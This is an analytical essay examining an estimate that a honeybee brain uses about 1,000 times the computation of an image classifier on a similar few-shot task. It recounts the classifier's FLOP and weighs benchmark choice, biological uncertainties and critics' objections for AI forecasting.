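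The forecast depends on how small a program could match the bees' score, and hardly at all on whether the bees were really categorising. If three or four crude measurements of a picture are enough, that program would be tiny, while the estimate of the bee's computation would not change. The comparison would then fail in the same way as the one with arithmetic. Running small classifiers on the sixteen pictures the bees saw would test this directly. Shor relied on published scores for a different set of images.

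### The classifier and its photographs

Shor chose the image set, CIFAR-FS, based on its resolution, because the number of pixels strongly affects how much computation a classifier needs. Each image is 32×32 pixels, about two and a half times as many pixels as her estimate for the bee. The set contains 100 categories with 600 photographs in each. Researchers usually use 64 categories for training, 16 for checking progress and 20 for the final test.

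*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) introduced MetaOptNet and tested it on CIFAR-FS and three other image sets. MetaOptNet's trained part is a twelve-layer network that turns a photograph into a long list of features. The network is trained on many small practice problems. In each one, a standard method called a support vector machine uses the features of a few labelled photographs to draw boundaries between five categories. The system then classifies more photographs from the same categories, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that boundaries drawn from its features would have classified them better. After training, the network stays fixed and only the boundaries are redrawn for each problem.

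The five-way one-shot test and the bee's task both require finding the best match for one image among a handful, but the role of the samples is roughly reversed. The bee was given one sample and had to find its match among four pictures, while the classifier is given one new picture and has to find its match among five labelled samples.

MetaOptNet got 72.8% right when trained on 80 categories, including 16 validation categories that Lee and colleagues added to the training set. The version trained on the other 64 got 72.0%. Both were among the best results of 2019, but by December 2020, when Shor consulted a public list of results, scores ranged from about 70% to about 90%. She picked MetaOptNet because its score was the lowest on the list and therefore the closest to the bees'.

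### Converting four choices into five

The bees chose among four options and the classifier among five, so Shor had to put their scores on one scale. She didn't know of a standard conversion, so she used a simple model that treats a classifier with n options as n separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per option, all with the same error rate. She found the error rate that gives a score of 60% with four options, applied it to five, and got about 55%.

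The following reconstruction uses her description, but the rule for ties is a guess and may differ from hers. Let e be the error rate. The classifier for the right option answers yes with probability 1 − e, and each of the others wrongly answers yes with probability e. If several answer yes, the system picks one of them at random. If none does, it picks at random from all n options. Then

accuracy = (1 − e) × [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ] ÷ (n × e) + e × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

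The first term covers the cases in which the right option gets a yes and wins any tie. The second covers lucky guesses when no option gets a yes. With four options and e = 0.21, the terms are 57.4% and 2.6%, for a total of 60%. With five options and the same e, they are 52.1% and 1.6%, for a total of about 54%.

Other simple models give similar answers. If the bee knows the answer on some visits and guesses on the rest, 60% becomes 57%. If the right picture attracts the bee 4.5 times as strongly as each wrong one, 60% becomes 53%. The choice of conversion moves the result by only a few points, far less than the gap between the bee and the classifier.

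Applied in reverse, the same formula converts MetaOptNet's 72.8% to an error rate of about 0.11, roughly half the bee's, and to about 77% with four options. Zhang's team published separate scores for two of their bees. On the fourth group of pictures, these two were right on 26 and 29 of their 34 visits each, or 81% combined, which is about as accurate as the classifier. On the third group they scored only 57%.

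### What the gap in accuracy does to the ratio

The efficiency ratio is meant to compare computation at equal performance, but MetaOptNet is more accurate than the average bee, so it presumably uses more computation than a model needs to match the bee. This makes the ratio too low and the predicted transformative model too large. Shor knew that the classifier was more accurate, but she thought the bees' pictures might be a bit harder than CIFAR-FS because the two kinds of flower look so alike. She also doubted that a more precise comparison would be worth the effort.

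Two of the earlier systems that Lee and colleagues list would have been a closer match for the bee. Relation Networks and Prototypical Networks, using networks of about four layers, scored 55.0% and 55.5% on the same test, almost exactly the bee's converted level. On another set of photographs, Lee and colleagues found that Prototypical Networks took 6 milliseconds per problem with a four-layer network and about 60 with a twelve-layer one. If time is roughly proportional to computation, comparing the bee with a system that performs at its level would raise the efficiency ratio about tenfold.

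However, accuracy depends on training as well as size. When Lee and colleagues gave Prototypical Networks their own twelve-layer network and training methods, it scored 72.2% on CIFAR-FS, as good as MetaOptNet. On the other photographs, MetaOptNet's twelve-layer network dropped from 64% to 51% when they left out the extra training data and the techniques that keep a network from memorising its training images. The four-layer version scored 53%. So the large network was no better than a small one without those additions, and a small network with better training might beat the bee. The ratio therefore depends on the training methods available at the time, as well as on the brain and the task.

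The choice of test categories makes an even larger difference. CIFAR-FS divides its 100 categories at random, so a test category is often closely related to some of the training categories. A second benchmark, FC100, uses the same 100 categories but keeps related ones together, so the test categories come from groups not used in training. On FC100, MetaOptNet's one-shot score was 41%, or 47% with the extra training categories, compared with the bee's 54% or 55%.

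FC100 is harder partly because its 20 test categories come from only four families, so the options in a problem often resemble each other, as the two kinds of flower did in the maze. It isn't obvious which benchmark is the fairer comparison for Zhang's pictures. If it is FC100, the model was less accurate than the bee, and the error in the ratio has the opposite sign.

### What the bee and the classifier had already seen

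The version of MetaOptNet that scored 72.8% was trained on 48,000 labelled photographs. Based on the settings that Lee and colleagues report, it went through about 21,000 practice problems of the same kind as the test. Each problem had 55 images, so the model processed more than a million images, counting repeats.

The bees had about 80 rewarded visits and four training pictures, and they practised a different task. Shor thought bees were orders of magnitude more sample-efficient than the models, meaning they need far fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. She found the bees' ability to learn more impressive, even though the models seemed to need less computation.

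But the bees had more to draw on than their 80 visits. Zhang's hive had one entrance into the test building and another to the outdoors, so the bees could fly among real flowers, stems and landscapes before and during the experiment. They also had whatever evolution had built into their visual system. Counting only the bees' visits to the maze omits all this, whereas MetaOptNet started from random weights, so the count of its training examples is complete. Shor acknowledged that background knowledge might explain the difference.

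These inequalities affect the ratio in different ways, and their net effect is hard to estimate from this experiment. The classifier had been trained on the exact task and the bees had not. With the same training, the bees would probably have scored higher, and matching them would have taken a larger model. But the bees also had experience of real flowers and landscapes, which helped them. A better design would control everything the animal has seen.

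### Giving chicks and networks the same visual experience

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has come close to doing this with newborn chicks. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control what they see from then on. In an experiment published in 2013, Wood raised each chick alone in a chamber whose only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. After a week, the chick had imprinted on the object, meaning that it tried to stay close to it. In the second week, the object appeared on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the other, and Wood's system recorded which one the chick spent more time near. The 35 chicks recognised their object from all eleven new ranges of viewpoints, even when the unfamiliar object looked more like the view they knew.

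A toy can look very different from behind than from the front, so this takes considerable generalisation from one example. Researchers have often assumed that neural networks would need huge numbers of images to do it. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this assumption on vision transformers, a type of network reputed to need especially large amounts of data. They rebuilt the chick's chamber in a video-game engine, sent a virtual animal through it, and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised chicks. They trained the networks only on these images.

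The training used no labels. It rewarded a network for giving similar descriptions to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, because things seen in quick succession are usually the same thing. At ten images per second, 80,000 images take a little over two hours to view. The networks went through them 100 times, which makes about nine days of continuous viewing, roughly comparable to a chick's week.

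In the main test, the networks recognised the object from new viewpoints about as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest network, which had a single layer, did worse than the others. Larger networks did not need more images than smaller ones. Pandey and colleagues concluded that vision transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems.

The test favoured the networks, though. To get an answer from a trained network, the researchers added a simple classifier, trained it on 11,000 labelled images of both objects from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks got no labels and had not seen the second object before the tests began. A chick's score also reflects motivation, as the bee's does, because the chick shows what it recognises only by where it chooses to stand. The result shows that the chick's surroundings contain enough information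 for a network to learn useful features, but not that the network would have solved the chick's problem without that labelled training.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to convolutional networks and several training methods, starting with only 10,000 images per condition. The networks again learned to recognise the object. Those that used time as a teaching signal tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which is better evidence of similar learning than an equal average score. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood looked for shared successes and failures with line drawings.

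These experiments suggest that at least part of the apparent gap in sample efficiency comes from how people count samples. A chick that has seen one object has seen it continuously for days, from many positions. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) similarly proposes that human babies can generalise because they repeatedly see the same individual objects. Zhang's bees also saw their four training pictures repeatedly, at changing distances and angles.

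Controlled rearing doesn't remove inherited knowledge, however. The post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* discusses a study by Wood's group which found that newborn chicks' sense that hidden objects still exist persists despite opposing evidence. A network that only fits its data would presumably learn whatever its world contained. Some of what looks inborn may come from activity in the visual system before birth, a possibility that *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores with artificial networks.

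Nobody has raised honeybees this way for Zhang's task. The chick experiments can't simply replace that task as a benchmark, because telling one object from another is far easier than sorting new pictures into categories, and because the experiments match what the animal and the network see without comparing how much computation each uses.

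## Counting the computation in a bee brain and in an image classifier

Calculating an efficiency ratio requires both counts to be in the same unit. The classifier's operations can be counted directly, because a network consists of multiplications and additions. A bee's brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so Shor first had to define FLOP/s for it. She used Joe Carlsmith's definition for the human brain, which is the computing power needed to simulate the brain in enough detail to do its tasks equally well.

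### Carlsmith's method

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers four kinds of estimate, based on the computation needed to simulate the brain's cells, a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, the physical limits that the brain's energy supply puts on computation, and the brain's communication bandwidth. Carlsmith gave the most weight to the first, which he calls the mechanistic method, and Shor applied it to the bee.

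Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's axon to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and changes how likely those neurons are to fire. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends out. A simulation can therefore ignore most of the cell's chemistry as long as the signals come out right. It still has to work out what each arriving spike does to the receiving neuron, and when each neuron fires:

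brain FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, his summary for the funder, Open Philanthropy, gives the human brain roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He thinks each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, which is less than many earlier estimates assumed. At that rate, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.

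He budgets 1 to 100 FLOP for each of them. One FLOP is enough if a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron, and the rest of the range allows for complications. For instance, Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* mentions a budget of 40 FLOP from a 2010 book by Rahul Sarpeshkar. Marblestone thought the figure reflected the way the response rises and fades over time, though he was unsure how Sarpeshkar had arrived at it.

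Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The top of that range is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that model unnecessary. Each half of the formula then comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimate does not count learning separately. Carlsmith thinks the computation for learning plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, was comfortable with counting spikes through synapses for everything except learning (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*). Pearlmutter also thought that gap junctions,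 which link neurons electrically, would be easy to model.

The result is an amount of computation that should be enough but may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The planner can work out how many bricks would replace that much steel, but not how few a better design would need.

The ratio compares a budget of this kind for the bee with the computation the classifier actually uses. Carlsmith finds the reasons to think his range is too high, such as redundancy among neurons and evolution's inability to redesign a brain from scratch, more compelling than the reasons to think it is too low. If he is right, the ratio makes the classifier look more efficient than it is.

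### Shor's figure for the bee

Shor took the numbers of neurons and synapses in a honeybee's brain from a 2001 review by Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa. For the other biological inputs, she used the logarithmic midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges for humans.

| Input | Value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10⁶ | none given | Published figure for bees |
| Synapses | 10⁹ | none given | Published figure for bees |
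| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1 | Human estimate, assumed to hold for bees |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 10 | 1 to 100 | Human estimate, assumed to hold for bees |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing | 10⁴ | 10² to 10⁶ | Human estimate, assumed to hold for bees |
| Share of the brain at work | one third | none given | Guess, from the size of one brain region |
| Time per choice | 5 seconds | none given | Guess |

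The arithmetic is short:

synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

neurons: 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

whole brain: 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

one choice: 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × ⅓ × 5 seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

About three-quarters of the total comes from computing when neurons fire, so the bee estimate depends most on the 10⁴ figure, which Carlsmith can only narrow to a range of four orders of magnitude. For the human brain, the formula's two terms are about equal at their central values, because a human neuron has more synapses on average than a bee neuron.

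Shor, who has no background in neuroscience, says she is very uncertain whether bee neurons resemble human ones in these respects. She relays a remark by researcher Carl Shulman that smaller animals tend to see faster changes than larger ones, which suggests that smaller animals' neurons may also fire more often.

The factor of one third is the share of the bee's neurons in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that Shor understood to be mostly responsible for visual processing and learning. That share could be too low, because much of a bee's visual processing happens earlier, in the optic lobes, and the classifier does little besides extract features from images. Counting the whole brain would triple the bee's figure. A third could equally be too high, since the mushroom bodies also do much besides vision. In a comparison with the human visual cortex, Carlsmith attributes only 0.3%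 to 10% of that region to recognising images. Applying the lowest of those percentages to the mushroom bodies would reduce Shor's figure to about 6 × 10⁷ FLOP.

The five-second figure has even less support. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, so if they came one at a time, a visit can't have lasted much more than 30 seconds. That time also included gaps between bees, flying and drinking. Shor calls her choice of five seconds somewhat arbitrary. The estimate of the bee's computation is proportional to the time, so a bee that decided in half a second would have used a tenth as much.

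### What newer insect data change

Biologists know much more about insect brains than they did in 2021, mainly from studying the fruit fly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews attempts to map and simulate whole brains. Complete synapse maps exist only for small organisms such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, so the bee's billion synapses remain a rough estimate. The fly's brain has 130,000 to 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, or about 360 synapses per neuron, compared with the 1,000 that Shor's figures imply for the bee. If bees had as few synapses per neuron as flies, the estimate for the whole bee brain would fall only from 1.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, because synapses account for a small part of it.

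Firing rates could matter more. No one has good measurements of the average rate across a whole fly brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues estimate an upper limit from the brain's energy supply. They convert the oxygen that a resting fly's brain consumes into ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, and get about 5 × 10¹² molecules per second. A spike uses about 9 million molecules, based on a calculation for a blowfly. Dividing the supply by that amount and by 140,000 neurons gives about 4 spikes per neuron per second. The real average must be lower, since this leaves no fuel for the synapses or for keeping a resting neuron ready to fire. At 4 spikes per second, Shor's figure for the bee would be about four times higher. The human range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second is well below this limit.

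The most useful new evidence on how much detail a simulated neuron needs comes from a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues built from its wiring map in 2024. Each of the model's more than 127,000 neurons adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total and fires at a threshold. The model's only adjustable number sets the strength of all synapses, and most of the brain's chemistry is left out. The model still predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in grooming the antennae, and the team checked these predictions against recordings and experiments on real flies.

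Simulations usually update every 0.1 milliseconds, so at a few operations per update, a neuron of this kind would require a few times 10⁴ FLOP/s, close to Shor's central value. This somewhat supports her figure, although feeding and grooming are much simpler than matching landscapes, and the model doesn't learn.

More detailed simulations would require far more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron requires 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s, based on models that treat it as either a single point or five connected compartments. At that rate, a million neurons would require between 3 × 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly 20 to 300 times Shor's figure for the bee.

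However, these researchers want to reproduce what happens inside the brain, while a forecaster only needs a model that matches its performance on the task. A simulation can also use a few orders of magnitude less computation if it updates synapses only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's method implicitly does, instead of updating everything at every step.

### The classifier, layer by layer

Shor estimated the classifier's computation from that of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, because the published description of MetaOptNet gives no FLOP count. By the count she used, ResNet-18 takes about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP to process a 112×112-pixel image. MetaOptNet uses a 12-layer network, ResNet-12, and 32×32-pixel images. Assuming that computation is proportional to both depth and number of pixels, she multiplied the ResNet-18 figure by 12/18 and by the ratio of the image areas, and got about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP.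 She divided the bee's 2 × 10¹⁰ by this to get her efficiency ratio of 1,000.

She added that a count from the network's description would probably be more accurate, but that she didn't know how to do one. Such a count requires only multiplication. Lee and colleagues specify four blocks of three convolutional layers each, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer. Each filter covers a 3×3 patch in every channel of its input. The channels are the three colours in the first layer and the outputs of earlier filters in later layers. A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a layer needs one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) for each weight at each position. After every block, the network halves the image's height and width.

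In the second block, for example, the first layer turns 64 channels into 160, which takes 9 × 64 × 160 = 92,160 weights. The other two layers have 9 × 160 × 160 = 230,400 weights each. A shortcut also carries the block's input past the three layers. A diagram in *MATE* (2020), which builds on the same network, shows a 1×1 filter on this path, which adds 64 × 160 = 10,240 weights. That makes 563,200 weights in total, and the network applies each of them at 256 positions.

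| Block | Positions | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 filters | 32 × 32 | 75,648 | 77 million |
| 160 filters | 16 × 16 | 563,200 | 144 million |
| 320 filters | 8 × 8 | 2,355,200 | 151 million |
| 640 filters | 4 × 4 | 9,420,800 | 151 million |
| Total | | 12.4 million | 523 million |

A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, so processing one image takes about 1.05 × 10⁹ FLOP, roughly fifty times Shor's estimate. The final step, which draws boundaries between the five categories, adds almost no computation because it solves for only 25 unknowns.

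Published counts agree with this total. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, list 525.3 million multiply-adds for a ResNet-12 on 32×32 images, which is within half a percent of the total here. *NTK-Guided Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2024) lists 3.53 billion operations for a ResNet-12 with 12.42 million parameters on photographs of 84×84 pixels. The same calculation for that image size gives 3.51 billion multiply-adds.

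Shor's shortcut failed mainly because the two networks process images at different resolutions. ResNet-18 shrinks the image to a quarter of its height and width before its main blocks, while this ResNet-12 runs its first block at full resolution. Relative to input size, each ResNet-12 block therefore covers about sixteen times as many positions as its ResNet-18 counterpart. The later ResNet-12 blocks also have more filters.

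Another factor of two comes from the units. Adding up ResNet-18's layers for a 112×112 image gives about 485 million multiply-adds, so the 5 × 10⁸ that Shor started from almost certainly counts each multiply-add as one operation rather than two. The remaining difference comes from rounding and an error in her printed formula, which has 122 pixels instead of 112.

With the corrected count, the bee uses about 20 times as much computation as the classifier, instead of 1,000 times.

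### How many images to charge for

The ratio of 20 counts the classifier's computation for only one image, the new one it has to label. Shor reasoned that the classifier has already processed the labelled examples by then. That is fair for the tests that Lee and colleagues ran, where each problem has five labelled images and 75 new ones, so the labelled images add little to the average computation per new image. But a bee in the maze looked at five pictures on every visit, the sample and the four choices. Counting five images for the classifier too raises its computation to 5.2 × 10⁹ FLOP and lowers the ratio to about 4. One of the classifier's own five-way problems with a single new image involves six images, which would make the ratio a little over 3.

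Even this comparison treats the two sides differently, since it counts the bee's computation per second and the classifier's per image. A flying bee receives a continuous stream of views. If a robot had to fly the maze using this network, and ran it ten times per second for the same five seconds, it would use about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, more than twice the bee's figure. A robot wouldn't need to look that often just to match pictures, and it isn't obvious how often the bee needs to either.

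Neither side of the ratio includes the computation used in training. By the usual rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. At that rate, training MetaOptNet on its million or so images took about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which the bee's whole brain would perform in a little over three days on Shor's figure. Shor reports that the bees' tests in the maze began after three days of training. The match is a coincidence, and it ignores what the bees already had from evolution and earlier foraging, but it shows that including training could change the comparison considerably.

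### A network that is only as good as the bee

Because MetaOptNet is more accurate than the average bee, the four-layer Prototypical Networks are a closer match on CIFAR-FS. They have 64 filters per layer. If those filters are 3×3 and the network halves the image after each layer, as is standard for this design, the same counting method gives 14 million multiply-adds, or 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP. That is about 1/37 of the ResNet-12's total and happens to be close to Shor's estimate. The ratio goes back up to about 700. Lee and colleagues' running times for two such networks differ by only about a factor of ten, probably because graphics chips use less of their capacity on small networks.

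Shor's figure of 1,000 is therefore about right for the network that matches her bees, though not for the one she chose. But this result depends on the benchmark. On FC100, the harder set made from the same photographs, the four-layer network scored only 35%, and none of the systems that Lee and colleagues list reached the bees' 54% or 55%. If FC100 is the fairer test, a classifier as good as the bees would probably have needed more computation than MetaOptNet, and the ratio would be below 20.

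Other reasonable choices give ratios in between. Shor thought that the bees saw their pictures at about 20×20 pixels. Running the ResNet-12 at that resolution would take about 3.7 × 10⁸ FLOP per image, for a ratio of 55. The ResNet-12 would presumably also make more mistakes, which would bring its accuracy closer to that of the bees.

Better network designs also reduce the computation needed. Wibowo and colleagues replaced the ResNet-12 with a network built for small devices, which needs 149 million multiply-adds. The smaller network averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the ResNet-12, on a related task in which a trained classifier must keep adding new categories from five examples each. With this network, the bee's ratio would be about 70.

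### The error range

All of these ratios use Shor's central figure for the bee. The bee's computation per choice is 3.3 × 10⁸ FLOP if every biological input is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP if every input is at the top.

| What the bee is compared with | FLOP | Ratio, low | Ratio, central | Ratio, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet, Shor's estimate | 2 × 10⁷ | 17 | 1,000 | 92,000 |
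| MetaOptNet, one image | 1.05 × 10⁹ | 0.3 | 20 | 1,800 |
| MetaOptNet, five images | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 0.06 | 4 | 350 |
| Four-layer network, one image | 2.8 × 10⁷ | 12 | 700 | 65,000 |
| Four-layer network, five images | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 2 | 140 | 13,000 |

With Shor's estimate of the classifier, the classifier was more efficient than the bee even at the lowest figure for the bee. After the recount, the range for MetaOptNet includes 1, so the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient. The four-layer network is more efficient than the bee across its whole range, but only because these ranges hold the share of the brain and the time per choice fixed. If the bee decides in one second using a tenth of its mushroom bodies, every ratio in the table drops by a factor of 50, and the low end for the four-layer network also falls well below 1. But the extremes require all of the biological inputs to be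 wrong in the same direction, which isn't very likely.

The range could be even wider. Carlsmith mentions deep-network models of single neurons that could suggest as much as 10²¹ FLOP/s for the human brain, ten thousand times the top of his range. Shor also made no deduction for the bee brain's other abilities. She thought this omission was probably the largest bias against the bee.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out when a forecaster divides the human brain's FLOP/s by the ratio, because the same method produces both the human figure and the bee figure in the ratio. If every spike and every neuron takes ten times more computation than Carlsmith assumed, in humans and bees alike, then the human figure and the ratio both rise tenfold, and the predicted size of a transformative model doesn't change.

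The important quantity is the ratio of human to bee brain size, which is about 10⁵ in neurons and 10⁵ to 10⁶ in synapses. This range is far narrower than that of the bee estimates, the highest of which is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The errors cancel only to the extent that bee and human neurons are alike, and the guesses about the third and the five seconds don't cancel at all, because they affect only the bee estimate.

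### Very small circuits

Models of bee vision raise a different problem, which is whether to count the bee's whole brain or only the part it needs for the task. The plus-sign model by MaBouDi and colleagues has only 50 simulated neurons in the lobula. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, a small network of this kind can also recognise human faces. The simulated neurons become tuned to particular directions and movements through exposure to images alone, without reward, and only a few of them need to be active to recognise something. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, says the number of neurons required for such tasks is "staggeringly small".

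At Shor's figure of 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, 50 neurons running for five seconds would use 2.5 × 10⁶ FLOP. If a bee's brain solves the maze with a circuit of about 50 neurons, the estimate of the bee's computation falls by a factor of 8,000, and the bee is about 400 times more efficient than MetaOptNet.

But the circuit is also a computer program, so a forecaster could just as well put it on the model's side of the division. If the circuit matched the bee's score, the whole-brain method would give a ratio of 8,000 in favour of the program. The same finding can therefore change the predicted size of a transformative model by more than six orders of magnitude, depending on which side it goes on.

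Neither calculation is reliable for the maze. The 50 neurons depend on earlier stages of the visual system and on a learning circuit, which also use computation. Telling two practised patterns apart is also easier than choosing among four unfamiliar pictures by category.

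## Whether a match on one task says anything about general ability

In a comment on Shor's post, Rohin Shah objected that the comparison matches one of a bee's many skills against the only skill the classifier has. He expects a model built for one task to need less computation than an animal that evolved to do many things, whichever of the animal's skills the researcher picks. If he is right, the method will underestimate the size of a transformative model, even with a perfect count of the computation on both sides.

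### Shah's three reasons

Shah's first reason is that bees use their eyes not only to recognise things but also to detect movement and judge depth, while the classifier's features only have to work for sorting photographs. Brain Inspired's *BI 134 Mandyam Srinivasan*, an interview with one of the biologists who ran the maze experiment, covers how bees steer, navigate and land, largely by balancing what they perceive against internal reference signals. The bees in the maze also had to fly and land, so some of the computation Shor attributed to picture matching may have been used for flying.

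Shah also suspected that a few-shot model would fail to generalise to very different images, such as stylised ones, while bees presumably would succeed. Another reader mostly agreed but remembered bees as surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes. Shor replied that bees are pretty good at classifying abstract shapes, citing the symmetry experiment, and that they might plausibly cope with stylised images too.

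Shah's claim is about moving from one sort of picture to another, and the symmetry experiment doesn't quite test this because the bees trained and tested on patterns of the same sort. Some bees have transferred what they learned from coloured pictures to grey ones, or from complex patterns to simplified versions. Bees also cope with images far from anything in nature. The Conversation's *Bees can learn the difference between European and Australian Indigenous art styles* describes bees that learned to tell Monet's paintings from Marawili's by whatever information best separated the two sets. The evidence on the classifier is clearer, as MetaOptNet's accuracy dropped sharply when the test categories were unlike its training categories, even though the images were still ordinary photographs.

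Shah's third reason is that a bee may lack motivation, so one that scores 60% may know the answer 90% of the time. It would then have to choose at random on nearly half of its visits. At least two of Zhang's bees can't have been that distracted, because they got 81% right on one group of pictures, and a bee that chose at random half the time could get at most about 63%. Their lower score on another group suggests that those pictures were harder, unless the bees' attention had also changed. Experimenters can reduce the problem by punishing mistakes. In the art experiment, every Monet came with a bitter taste and every Marawili with a sweet one, whereas a bee that chose wrongly in Zhang's maze only lost time.

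### A guess of 20

Shah made what he called a wild guess that these considerations changed Shor's conclusion by a factor of about 50, and he gave no breakdown of that figure. A transformative model would then need one-twentieth of the human brain's computation, instead of the one-thousandth that her ratio implied. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the model would need 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The right correction depends on the work the model has to do. A transformative model might be a specialist too, and could then have the same advantage over a person that the classifier has over a bee. Shah thought this was somewhat true, but he suspected that transformative work would require a fairly broad understanding of the world, which would remove much of the specialist's advantage. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, notes that Cotra thought an ecosystem of interacting technologies, as in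 the industrial revolution, might be a more likely route than a single all-purpose model. If many specialists share the work, each can be small, and Shah's correction matters less.

Shah's 20 is different from the ratio of about 20 that comes from recounting MetaOptNet's arithmetic. Shah accepted Shor's count and discounted it for generality, while the recount corrects the arithmetic without adjusting for generality. Applying both corrections lowers the ratio to 0.4, which makes the transformative model two and a half times the size of the brain. For the small four-layer network that matched the bees' score, the corrected ratio is 14.

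### How much of the brain works on the task

Another commenter on Shor's post called the comparison of computation "pretty sketchy". He argued that a bee's visual system can classify many different things and that probably only a small part of it processes the pictures in the maze, whereas a neural network generally uses all its parameters. If bees had to do only this one task to survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons.

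Shah and Carl Shulman had raised this problem with Shor, but she wasn't sure how to correct for it. She partly corrected for it by applying Carlsmith's range for the human visual cortex, 0.3% to 10%, to the bee's mushroom bodies. Even at 0.3%, she wrote, bees would be about one order of magnitude less efficient than the classifier. Her figures for computation alone give a factor of 3, and she presumably raised the estimate because the bees were also less accurate.

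| Share of the mushroom bodies at work | Ratio, Shor's count | Ratio, MetaOptNet recounted | Ratio, four-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 700 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 70 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.06 | 2 |

Shor's reply works for her own count, since the ratio stays above 1 in every row. But it fails for MetaOptNet after the recount, because a bee that uses only 0.3% of its mushroom bodies is about 17 times more efficient than the classifier. The percentages are also guesses about one region of the human brain, and Shor had no independent reason to think they hold for a different structure in an insect.

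Shah's factor of 50 has the same effect on the ratio as a share of 2%, which is close to the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. But the two objections overlap, since both rest on the bee's brain doing more than the benchmark task. A forecaster who divided by 50 for generality and then divided again for partial use would count much of the same unused tissue twice.

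The classifier also uses more computation than it needs. One reader with practical experience pointed out that engineers can cut a network's computation by at least a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy, by storing its numbers less precisely or skipping the many weights that are close to zero. A forecaster who counts only the part of the bee's brain that works on the task should arguably also count only the computation the network needs for it.

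The commenter who called the comparison sketchy also suggested getting around the difficulty by comparing a whole bee with a whole machine. Engineers could combine many machine-learning algorithms in a drone and see how much of a bee's behaviour it reproduced. The drone would have to fly, land, find its way home and learn a kind of arithmetic. World Economic Forum (2019) describes bees that learned over 100 trials that blue meant "add one" and yellow meant "subtract one", then applied the rules to new numbers. The drone would also need something like the dance a forager uses to tell its nestmates the distance and direction of food, which Giurfa (2025) mentions in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*.

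A broad comparison is much more complicated, as the commenter admitted, and hard to score. Cotra relied on her impression when she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. Alexander asked what it was supposed to be impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Shor's narrow task at least gives numerical scores for both the animal and the AI.

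### Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons

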